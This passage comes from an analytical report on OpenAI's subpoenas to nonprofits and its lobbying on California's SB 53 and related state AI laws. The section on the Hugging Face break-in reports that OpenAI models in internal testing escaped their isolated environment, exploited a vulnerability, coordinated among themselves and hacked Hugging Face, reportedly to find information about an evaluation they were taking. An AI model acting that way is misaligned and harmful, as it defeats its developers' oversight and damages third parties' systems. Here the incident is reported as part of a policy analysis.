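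These objections make a strong case that Request 7 was too broad, but neither Calvin nor Kwon mentioned any court ruling on it.

### The magistrate judge's order

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised OpenAI more broadly" for its conduct in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side collects evidence. The judge did criticize the company. Field reports that a judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempts to acquire it began to reconsider in August, after seeing the scope of the discovery that OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening."

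The remark probably comes from the ruling Koenig (2025) describes in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. At the end of August, a federal magistrate judge blocked further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and held that questions about it and any involvement by Meta would have to wait. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that their requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years."

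Calvin was right that the judge objected to how much OpenAI was asking for, though "chastised" is a strong word for it. But the judge was ruling on a dispute about Musk's bid, not on the subpoenas to nonprofits. The order weakens OpenAI's case for Request 9, in which the company asked Encode about the same bid, but does not settle whether OpenAI could ask about SB 53.

### What Encode handed over

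Encode sent a formal objection and gave OpenAI no documents. Calvin told Goldman that Encode had refused because Musk does not fund it, and that OpenAI had "not said anything since." Kwon wrote that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the materials and refused to provide others, in exchanges that were civil on both sides. He said discovery had closed, "and that's that," but complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

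This outcome makes it harder to accept Kwon's account of Request 7 as an opening position. If OpenAI had expected to negotiate, Encode's objection gave it an obvious chance to propose a version limited to Musk, but by Calvin's account it never replied. Kwon treated the close of discovery as the end of the matter, but he did not say whether OpenAI had offered to narrow Request 7 before then. The lawsuit continued without Encode's documents and reached opening statements in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026).

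### Did OpenAI mean to intimidate Calvin?

Calvin inferred OpenAI's motive from the timing, the visit to his home and the contents of Request 7. Nobody has published an internal message or other direct evidence of what the company intended.

The choice of recipients suggests that OpenAI was more concerned with its restructuring than with SB 53. Encode's two fellow sponsors of the bill, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, are not among the seven groups known to have received subpoenas by October 20. The subpoena to Johnston did not mention SB 53. OpenAI did ask LASST about legislation, but the bills were SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before, and AB 501, which might have blocked the restructuring. OpenAI seems to have asked each group about whatever it had been working on. This makes a plan to stop SB 53 less likely, but it is still troubling because it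 means the company was using a lawsuit against Musk to examine its critics' political work.

OpenAI may also have sincerely believed that Musk was behind its critics, even if its evidence was poor. The Decoder reports that OpenAI suspected a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street.

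The journalist Timothy Lee said that in 20 years of covering similar cases, he had never heard of a company behaving this way. But he thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, without its leaders wanting to harass anyone. thezvi found this explanation harder to believe after Kwon defended the subpoena as routine instead of apologizing for it.

The most notable criticism came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Stressing that he spoke for himself, he wrote on X that the company's conduct "doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us," but thought OpenAI could fight him using public information and engage productively on bills like SB 53. He did not accuse his colleagues of deliberate intimidation. He compared the episode to an earlier scandal over OpenAI's nondisparagement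 agreements with departing employees, which had convinced him that the company would lose public trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy."

The subpoenas burdened their recipients, whatever OpenAI intended. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, although free legal help saved Encode thousands of dollars or more. Johnston told Field that every insurer he approached afterwards refused to sell him legal coverage, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

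## Did OpenAI oppose SB 53 or improve it?

OpenAI never registered as an opponent of SB 53, but it tried to weaken the bill by asking Newsom in its letter to exempt companies with certain federal or European commitments. It is much harder to tell who obtained the amendments that weakened the bill in September 2025, because Wiener's office has declined to say.

thezvi quotes the LinkedIn post that helped prompt Calvin's thread, in which OpenAI executive Lehane wrote that the company had "worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version offered "a clearer path to harmonize California's standards with federal ones." Kwon, another OpenAI executive, said only that the company had not opposed the bill and had commented on harmonization. As evidence that OpenAI was not against regulation, he noted that it had signed the EU's Code of Practice early and had told its staff they could publicly disagree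 with it about SB 1047.

Calvin wrote that he "literally laughed out loud" at Lehane's claim. He added that there was "more I could go into" about OpenAI's conduct on SB 53 but gave no details, so the remark isn't evidence. He answered Kwon mainly by quoting other critics. In 2026, he said OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken both SB 53 and SB 1047, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*.

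Lehane's and Kwon's statements are compatible, since a company can ask for changes to a bill without opposing it. Whether the changes are improvements depends on who is judging. Lehane's example of an improvement was a closer fit with federal standards, which helps a company that has to comply with both state and federal rules, but Calvin wanted California to have strong rules of its own.

### OpenAI's official position

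The legislature's records support Kwon's account. The Senate Rules Committee verified its lists of supporters and opponents on September 9, 2025, after the last major amendments, and OpenAI is on neither. The eight opponents were all business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published lists for a hearing two days later. Anthropic is listed there as a supporter, and OpenAI is on neither list.

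Nobody spoke for OpenAI at the hearing either, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms weren't taking a position. He said he couldn't speak for them, although Dixon pointed out he had met with them.

Lobbying totals don't show whether OpenAI opposed SB 53 or improved it. OpenAI spent more than $155,000 lobbying California officials in 2025, up from nearly $140,000 in 2024, its first year of lobbying there, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Anthropic, which supported SB 53, spent more than $200,000, and Meta spent at least $4.6 million. OpenAI's 2025 total doesn't show how much went to SB 53 or what its lobbyists asked for.

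The legislature lists only those who register a position, so a company can seek changes to a bill without being listed. It can talk to the staff of the bill's author, write to the governor or let a trade association argue on its behalf. Some groups register as "oppose unless amended," meaning they will drop their opposition if they get certain changes. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) took this position on SB 53.

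CCIA and another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, later urged Newsom to veto the bill. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that the groups' members include some of the large AI companies, but it does not name OpenAI as a member, so their opposition is not good evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI had a more direct route through the governor. Lehane told Politico in 2026 that he and OpenAI's other lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors, whose offices "end up being where the proverbial buck stops." Politico reported that both states acted after "substantial input from OpenAI lobbyists." Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's AI policy. As a lobbyist, Lehane has reasons to exaggerate his influence, but if his account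 is even roughly right, Kwon understated OpenAI's role when he described it as providing comments.

Some journalists have overstated OpenAI's opposition. GovTech describes Meta and OpenAI as "among the largest and most vocal opponents of the bill," which is hard to reconcile with the official lists or with the companies' statements when Newsom signed it. Meta called the law a positive step, and OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government." The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI's position more accurately. Despite its title, it reports that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it.

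### Who asked for the late amendments?

Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press in September 2025 that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He named two industry participants: Anthropic, which had given technical assistance, and TechNet, which had held discussions with Wiener.

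Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff would not say who had asked for particular edits. The San Francisco Public Press then requested legislative records. It received letters that organizations had sent to committees, but no communications with Wiener or his staff, which the legislature may withhold under a legal exemption.

| Late change | Who is known to have wanted it | Evidence about OpenAI |
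|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million | No one by name; trade groups objected to exempting smaller developers | Its letter sought relief for smaller developers, but no source ties it to the change |
| Outside audits dropped | No one by name | None; the audits were still in the bill after its letter |
| Whistleblower protection limited to employees in safety roles | AI companies, according to Encode; trade groups also objected to the section | No source names it |
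| Model theft reportable only if someone is hurt | No one by name | None |

Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, told the Assembly committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. He said they addressed "good faith concerns about large developers." This is awkward for Calvin, because his own organization had publicly described the changes favorably a month before his thread. But Billen was asking legislators to pass the bill that day, so he had good reason to present it as a consensus.

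Billen's testimony links the governor's office to the amendments as a group, and Lehane later said OpenAI had worked through that office. It is therefore plausible that OpenAI influenced the final text, but these statements do not link the company to any particular change.

The removal of the auditing requirements shows how little can be inferred from timing. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations still described them in its analysis for August 20, nine days after OpenAI's letter, and the September 5 version of the bill had none. OpenAI might have asked for the change in between, but so might any of the other companies or the governor's staff.

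Trade groups probably did not ask for the higher revenue threshold. In their joint letter, the Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet complained that SB 53 ignored small companies with powerful models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Lehane, however, had argued that smaller developers needed relief. But OpenAI gained nothing directly from the change, because it remained one of the few companies large enough to face the bill's heaviest duties.

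The whistleblower amendment has the clearest link to AI companies. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told the San Francisco Public Press that the companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. The final law protects only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, while earlier drafts also covered contractors and board members. Gandhi did not name the companies, and he partly defended the compromise, saying Encode took their worries about trade secrets seriously. The same article cites Rolling Stone for the claim that "the company" had worked to weaken SB 53, but "the company" could mean either OpenAI or the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

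OpenAI's influence is easiest to suspect in the clause that lets a company follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting. The clause is a much smaller version of what Lehane requested. He praised it when he wrote that OpenAI had improved the bill, implying that the company deserved some credit for the clause, but he did not claim to have written it.

### Did OpenAI try to stall the bill?

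There is much less evidence that OpenAI tried to stall SB 53 than that it tried to weaken the bill. No source reports that the company asked legislators to hold the bill or asked Newsom to veto it. The known veto requests came from trade groups.

OpenAI preferred federal rules and was among the companies that had warned about the effects of state AI legislation, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025). A federal law preempting state rules would have been worse for SB 53 than any delay. But support for preemption is a position on who should regulate AI, and doesn't show that OpenAI tried to slow this bill in Sacramento.

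### "Reverse federalism" in New York and Illinois

By spring 2026, Congress was deadlocked and OpenAI had turned to the states. Lehane called the strategy "reverse federalism." He told Politico he wanted large states to "mirror each other" to create a national standard in practice. His model was data privacy, where industry lobbyists had persuaded many states to pass nearly identical laws after Congress failed to act. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, especially because they did not let people sue over violations.

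Lehane also said OpenAI had engaged with states such as California because they were clearly going to regulate AI, and the only open question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. This fits the letter to Newsom. OpenAI was trying to influence the contents of a law that it expected to pass in some form.

Under this strategy, OpenAI could also use SB 53 to argue against stricter laws. The New York legislature had passed the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. OpenAI lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to align the bill with SB 53, as did Leading the Future, a super PAC partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hochul then sent legislators a draft that replaced their bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to reporting cited by the San Francisco Public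 Press.

The Public Press reports that the bill's sponsors resisted and kept its stronger provisions, but Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had watered the law down. Either way, OpenAI was promoting SB 53 in New York as an alternative to tougher rules, so its praise there is not evidence that it had wanted a strong law in California.

In Illinois, OpenAI endorsed a bill that required outside audits of AI developers, a requirement that California had dropped and New York did not have. Calvin told Politico he would have expected the company to push for a law without audits, like those in the other two states. He said OpenAI's earlier lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard," but its approach in Illinois looked more like "a deliberate reset."

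### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had exploited a security vulnerability and were reportedly looking for information about an evaluation they were taking. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the models had used message boards to work together without human involvement.

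OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident explains much of this result. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it was not a reportable loss of control, and no reported damage reached the scale the law treats as catastrophic.

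A model's escape from a test environment comes closest to the category for models that deceive their own developer, which requires no injury. But an escape does not necessarily involve deception or show the higher catastrophic risk that this category also requires.

SB 53's other disclosure rules did not help either. The models were still in testing, so OpenAI did not yet have to publish a transparency report on them, and its confidential summaries of internal risks can reach the state months after an incident.

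One of the September 2025 amendments contributed to this gap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm." The San Francisco Public Press explained at the time that the RAISE Act, which New York legislators passed in 2025, also covered incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm. A rule like that would have been more likely to cover the break-in. After the break-in, Wiener said Newsom should have gone with his original draft.

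### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. According to The Next Web, it was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

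The proposal would address a weakness in SB 53, but it closely follows what had just happened to OpenAI. Under this definition, a model that escaped and damaged a computer system without compromising confidential information might not count. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier, so OpenAI was not the first to ask for tougher rules.

On X, Calvin welcomed the specific request, saying that policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before release and that it helped to have OpenAI say so. He was less impressed by the slogan "reverse federalism," which he wrote "seems kinda like normal federalism to me." He also found OpenAI's statement about supporting SB 53 "a little funny," given how the company had behaved while the bill was under debate.

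OpenAI made its proposal in the final days of the legislative session, which left California very little time to act. Newsom's deadline for signing that year's bills was September 30, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's spokesperson responded when Politico asked about the proposal. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendments failed.

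Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes could protect OpenAI from competition. Monitoring takes staff, technology and computing power, and he argued that the cost could become a "moat" against smaller developers. OpenAI had made a similar point about smaller developers in its letter to Newsom a year earlier.

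This objection depends on who would have to comply. If California applied the new duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, OpenAI and its largest rivals would have to comply, and startups would be exempt. Smaller companies would face more risk if the duties covered every frontier developer or the state later lowered the threshold. Kimura himself accepted that the rules could benefit OpenAI and still be necessary.

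OpenAI may also have had motives other than commercial advantage. It needed to restore trust after the break-in, and it had little to lose by publicly requesting regulation while the outcome was uncertain. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit suggested that the company could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and take credit for restraining them.

OpenAI's position in 2026 is evidence against the idea that it opposes all state regulation of frontier AI, an idea its 2024 letter on SB 1047 might suggest. It endorsed audits in Illinois and asked California for a duty that SB 53 does not contain. But that position is poor evidence of how the company lobbied in 2025. By 2026, OpenAI was supporting a law that had already lost its audits and much of its whistleblower protection, and it had not publicly supported the stronger July version. The break-in had also given it a reason to change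 its mind. Calvin assumes that OpenAI had changed course when he describes Illinois as a reset, so a sincere change in 2026 would be consistent with his account of 2025.
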